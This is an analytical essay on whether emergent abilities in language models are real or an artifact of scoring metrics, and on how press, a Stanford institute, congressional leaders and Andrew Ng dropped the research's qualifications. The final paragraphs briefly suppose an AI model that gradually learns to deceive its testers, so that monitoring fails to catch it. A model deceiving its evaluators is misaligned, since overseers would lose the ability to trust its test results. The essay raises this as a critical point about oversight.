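The researchers traced the leap to attention, the mechanism that weights earlier tokens when a model predicts the next one. A model has many attention heads, each with its own pattern. Around the time of the leap on the repetition task, one head went from spreading its attention almost evenly to focusing on the previous token, and another began to focus on the token to copy.

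To test whether these patterns caused the improvement, Baherwani and colleagues took the copy saved just before the leap and gave 16 of its heads the attention patterns from the copy saved just after. This recovered most of the later performance without further training. They also trained small models on artificial puzzles whose correct attention pattern they knew. On one puzzle, a model made no progress in 10,000 steps, but learned almost immediately when they nudged its attention toward the right pattern.

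In this work, the change is abrupt even in the probability of a single token, and the random seed affects when it happens and, in smaller models, whether it happens at all. The paper also describes earlier work by Rosie Zhao and colleagues, who found that models of the same size tend either to solve a task reliably or to fail entirely, depending on the seed. A graph with one model at each size can therefore show a jump that is partly due to chance.

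But a leap during one model's training is different from a leap between model sizes. Larger Pythia models are more likely to succeed and learn faster on average, and both trends could be gradual. Different prompts for the same task also produce leaps at different times, so the average score on a long test could rise smoothly even if the model learns each answer suddenly. This fits the theory that models learn skills in separate chunks, which add up to a smooth fall in loss. Baherwani and colleagues caution that they studied elementary skills in models with under a billion parameters, and that larger models and more sophisticated skills may behave differently.

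### Forecasting with better measurements

In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) looked for the kind of smooth metric that Wei asked for. They gave models solutions written by an expert (a person or a stronger model) and, at each token, recorded measurements such as how highly the model ranked the expert's next token and how uncertain it was. Weighting ten such measurements in eight ways gave them 80 candidate metrics. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still rate the right steps as likely when given them, so these metrics can show progress while the test score is at chance.

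The researchers tried this on OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They used the first 80,000 steps of its training to forecast its accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks at 1.4 million steps. The average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from the amount of training.

Results on individual benchmarks varied a lot around the average. The new metrics gave the best forecast on only five of the ten benchmarks. On MMLU they were off by 0.1 points, but on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, they were off by 6.9 points, while the forecast based on the amount of training was almost exact. Patel and colleagues describe their method as comparable even where another forecasts better, which is too generous for OpenBookQA.

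The same paper shows a limit to Du and colleagues' result. Patel and colleagues compared 18 models from different families on hard reasoning tests and found that the models' loss on ordinary web text predicted their ranking poorly, with an average correlation of 0.36. A combination of the new metrics reached 0.81. Loss may predict scores well among models that share the same training text, but it is much less informative across families.

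These results concern only predictability, since a rise can be forecast accurately whether it is sudden or gradual. They weaken the claim that task scores can't be forecast, but they only partly answer Wei, who wanted to know whether small models could be used to predict when a larger one would gain an ability. The accuracy forecasts cover a single model during its own training, and Patel and colleagues have not shown that they work across model sizes or on hard reasoning tests.

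## How the finding lost its qualifications in press and policy

The unqualified version of the Stanford finding appeared months before Wired retitled Ornes's article, when a Stanford institute published almost the same headline in May 2023. Journalists had earlier exaggerated in the other direction, and some of the later coverage was a reaction to that.

### Skills that appear from nowhere

Ornes's earlier article on emergence appeared in Quanta Magazine in March 2023, six weeks before the Stanford preprint. According to its subheading, large models had "started to display startling, unpredictable behaviors", and Ornes wrote of "hundreds" of emergent abilities. He described these as tasks that big models can complete and smaller ones can't, which would include skills that grow gradually. Jumps were much rarer, and Ornes reported further down that the BIG-bench researchers found breakthroughs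 on about 5% of their tasks, roughly ten of the 204.

Partway through, the article also gave an early hint of the Stanford argument by showing that a jump could depend on how researchers set the test. One BIG-bench task asked models to name a film from a string of emojis. The simplest models wrote nonsense, medium-sized ones guessed *The Emoji Movie*, and the most complex answered *Finding Nemo*. But when Ethan Dyer, a Google researcher who helped organize the benchmark, and his colleagues made the task multiple-choice, accuracy rose more gradually with size.

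Television coverage omitted such details. In CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, a *60 Minutes* report broadcast on April 16, 2023, the correspondent Scott Pelley called emergent properties the "most mysterious" of the AI issues he had covered. "Some AI systems are teaching themselves skills that they weren't expected to have," he said. His example was a Google program that, after a few prompts, had supposedly adapted by itself to Bengali, a language "it was not trained to know". AIwire (2023) reported that Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, accused CBS and Google of "peddling AI hype".

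CSET objects that no scientific definition of emergence has included models teaching themselves. Pelley also left out scale, which is central to both the 2022 and Stanford definitions. He didn't compare a large model with a small one, so experiments on how scores change with size could neither support nor refute his claim.

### The first headlines about the paper

Schaeffer and colleagues posted their preprint on April 28, 2023. Within days, Vice published a news report headlined *Scary 'Emergent' AI Abilities Are Just a 'Mirage' Produced by Researchers, Stanford Study Says*. Unlike Wired's title, the headline attributed the claim to a study, but it dropped the question mark from the paper's title and added "scary" and "just". Readers who didn't know that the researchers had only chosen a scoring rule could also take "produced by researchers" as an accusation of fakery.

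Vice described an emergent ability as one that a model suddenly displays and "ostensibly was not designed to possess". This is closer to Pelley's use of the term than to the Stanford researchers', and Vice presented the Stanford paper as an answer to *60 Minutes*. It also contrasted the paper with *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, in which Microsoft researchers described what OpenAI's GPT-4 could do. Vice did tell readers that the Stanford researchers had worked with an older model, GPT-3.

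Some of the strongest wording in the Vice report came from the researchers, who wrote in a joint email that "there's no giant leap of capability" and that the models had improved gradually and predictably. They also connected their result to the fear of losing control of AI, although none of their experiments tested for deception or malice. If abilities appear suddenly, they explained, the successor to a trustworthy model might unpredictably turn out "toxic or deceptive or malicious".

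The same email contains an analogy that is more careful than the headline. Suppose someone rates baseball players by their average hitting distance. The scores will probably be spread out smoothly. If the rating instead depends on whether that average exceeds 325 feet, many players will score 0 and only the best will score 1. "Both metrics are valid," the researchers wrote, and the mistake is to be surprised by the second result. It is hard to call a jump "just a mirage" when a valid measurement shows it.

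Brian King, who wrote up a discussion of the paper for the Austin ML Journal Club in February 2024, singled out Vice's "scary" for criticism. He thinks the word moves the conversation toward sentience and existential risk, which he considers mostly unrelated to the paper's content. He also notes that machine-learning papers tend to use more eye-catching language than papers in many other fields, and that others can easily misinterpret and strengthen it. King is right that the experiments have little to do with sentience or existential risk. But the researchers had brought up dangerous capabilities in the paper's introduction and in their email to Vice, so the journalists didn't invent the connection.

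### Stanford's own version

On May 8, 2023, Stanford's AI institute, HAI, published a news item titled *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*. The title makes the same claim as Wired's except for the word "ostensible", which keeps part of the researchers' qualification by marking the abilities as claimed. However, the title leaves out "some" and "appear", and the article omits the researchers' statement that language models may still have emergent abilities.

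The article's subheading also makes a stronger claim than Schaeffer does. He says that he and his colleagues have no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". The subheading presents this lack of evidence as a finding that large language models "are not greater than the sum of their parts".

A remark about risk also loses its qualification. The article mentions an open letter, signed by more than 1,000 people, that called for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments, partly because of "emergent capabilities". It then reports Schaeffer's view that people can "perhaps" set that particular concern aside. In the last paragraph, the "perhaps" is gone: "We don't need to worry about accidentally stumbling onto artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Schaeffer adds that AGI could still have huge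 consequences, "but if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming."

The paper gives little support for this. Its forecasting advice concerns scores on particular tasks, and Schaeffer and colleagues don't propose a metric for general intelligence or forecast when any model will reach it.

The institute also simplified the BIG-bench analysis. According to its news item, 25 of the 29 metrics the researchers looked at showed "continuous, linear growth" in ability. The conference version of the paper has 39 metrics, and for most of them the researchers reported only that they found no jumps, which would also be true of a score that barely changes with model size.

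Other outlets kept more of the uncertainty. Tech Xplore, a science news site, included the researchers' disclaimer in its report the same month. The Decoder's headline, *AI's most puzzling aspect has just been challenged*, leaves the outcome open, and the article's opening lines say that the abilities "may be" more mirage than real phenomenon. TechTalks' *Are the emergent abilities of LLMs like GPT-4 a mirage?* (2023) kept the question mark, and its author wrote that "some of these abilities might be misunderstood". But the headline names GPT-4, which the Stanford researchers did not test.

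### What a title can do to a reader

Experiments on other headlines suggest how much the wording matters. *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2014) tested headlines that emphasized a secondary point of an article. Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory* describes one experiment in which 51 students read invented news stories, including one about burglaries that had risen slightly in the short term but fallen substantially over the long term. Those who saw a headline about the rise scored 46% on a memory test, compared with 58% for those whose headline gave the main trend. According to a New Yorker account quoted in StatsChat's *How headlines sometimes matter* (2014), readers still drew sound inferences from the factual articles because the mismatch was obvious enough for them to correct. All the students had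 an article to read, so the scores don't show what happens to people who see only the headline.

A title that states a conclusion isn't necessarily harmful. Wager, Altman and colleagues (2016), in *Do declarative titles affect readers’ perceptions of research findings?*, gave 144 doctors and medical or dental students two research summaries about an invented drug. The first was the same for everyone. The second described a controlled trial, and its title either named the comparison or stated that the drug reduces pain. After each summary, participants marked their belief in the drug on a 100-millimeter line. Belief rose by an average of 39.8 millimeters with the neutral title and 32.6 with the declarative one. The difference was not statistically significant, and it shrank to 2.4 millimeters after adjusting for the groups' different starting points. However, many participants were at a lecture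 on judging evidence, and the declarative title matched the trial's result, whereas Wired's title states more than the article supports.

Qualifications missing from a paper's title also tend to be missing from the news. *What's not in the news headlines or titles of Alzheimer disease articles?* examined coverage of Alzheimer's research done in mice. It found that 46.2% of news headlines mentioned mice or used a similar qualifying word when the paper's title mentioned mice, compared with 10.4% when it didn't. The comparison is observational, so other differences between the papers could explain part of the gap. Schaeffer and colleagues put a question mark in their title, but the qualifier "some" appeared only inside the paper.

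### A letter from Congress

By the end of 2023, the finding had reached American lawmakers. On December 14, leaders of the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee wrote to Laurie Locascio, director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency then setting up an AI Safety Institute. The committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, signed the letter along with four subcommittee leaders, two from each party, according to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023).

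When the committee leaders urged NIST to be careful about the research it funded, they described a finding of emergent capabilities as "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis". Their footnotes cite *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* as the debunked work and the Stanford paper as the analysis. Vice had contrasted the same two papers that spring, though the lawmakers may have connected them on their own.

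The Stanford paper can't debunk the Microsoft one because they address different questions. The Microsoft researchers had argued that one model, GPT-4, could solve new and difficult problems without special prompting. Schaeffer and colleagues studied how scores change across models of different sizes, and GPT-4 was not among them. Even if every reported jump came from the scoring, GPT-4 could still have solved the problems. There were other reasons to doubt the Microsoft paper. Bender called it "speculative fiction", but her criticism was not a statistical analysis.

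In its explainer, CSET instead takes the work the lawmakers call "debunked" to be Wei and colleagues' 2022 paper. This is an easy mistake, since the Stanford researchers were answering that paper. CSET's reading would make the lawmakers' sentence more accurate, but "debunked" would still be too strong. Schaeffer and colleagues summarize their result as showing that the choice of metric is "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities". "Rigorous" is generous too, at least for the mathematics, since the researchers introduce one step in an appendix as "an approximation that would make most mathematicians cry".

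CSET criticizes exaggeration on both sides, but its summary of the Stanford experiments is slightly too favorable. Like Ornes, it describes the addition problems as three-digit, and it says the researchers could "directly predict" a jump that others had already reported.

### From smooth curves to "plenty of time"

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, drew the most ambitious conclusion from the paper in a letter titled *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI’s Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*. The letter opened issue 266 of his weekly newsletter, The Batch. It dates to September 11, 2024, two weeks before issue 268 came out.

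Ng begins with a story about hide-and-seek. His five-year-old daughter told her younger brother to send their father to the wrong room, but she whispered so loudly that Ng heard her. He takes this as a reminder that most abilities, including deception, develop slowly. If AI ever learns to deceive people deliberately, he is "sure we will see it coming from far away".

He summarizes the Stanford paper fairly and keeps the hedge that emergent properties "might be" an artifact of the metric. He illustrates the argument with a combination lock that opens only if all ten digits are correct. He infers from the gradual progress on each digit that AI's abilities in general, and its capacity for harm, will grow gradually. He is therefore confident that, as long as developers keep testing and monitoring their systems, there will be "plenty of time to spot issues in advance".

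The lock analogy weakens this conclusion more than it supports it. A ten-digit lock stays shut when only nine digits are correct. If accuracy per digit rises from 70% to 90%, the chance of getting all ten right rises from about 3% to 35%. A harmful project that depends on ten consecutive steps would follow the same curve, so steady progress on each step could still produce a sudden rise in successful attempts. Testers would have warning only if they were already measuring the steps separately and knew how to combine the results.

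CSET illustrates that difficulty with an experiment by the RAND Corporation, a research organization, in which groups of researchers spent hundreds of hours devising and scoring plans for biological attacks, some with a language model's help and some without. The models of the time didn't seem to help. CSET says a continuous metric might have predicted the scale at which future models would make a difference, but developing one would not be straightforward. Designing and running the trials also took almost a year after GPT-4's release, and the model was available to the public throughout.

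Abilities that improve smoothly with model size don't necessarily improve gradually over time. Developers build a limited number of models, and each can be many times larger than the one before, as with the two largest GPT-3 models in the Stanford experiment. A company that scaled up this much could go from a weak model to a strong one in a single release, even if the underlying curve were smooth.

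Forecasting also has a mixed record. CSET describes competitions run by Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt, in which forecasters predicted AI test scores for real money. In 2021 they greatly underestimated how well models would do on some tasks a year later. Their next round of forecasts was much more accurate.

Deception is another problem because it affects the tests themselves. Ng's daughter gave her plan away by whispering too loudly. A model that gradually got better at deceiving people would probably also get better at deceiving its testers, so its progress could be smooth and still hard to see.
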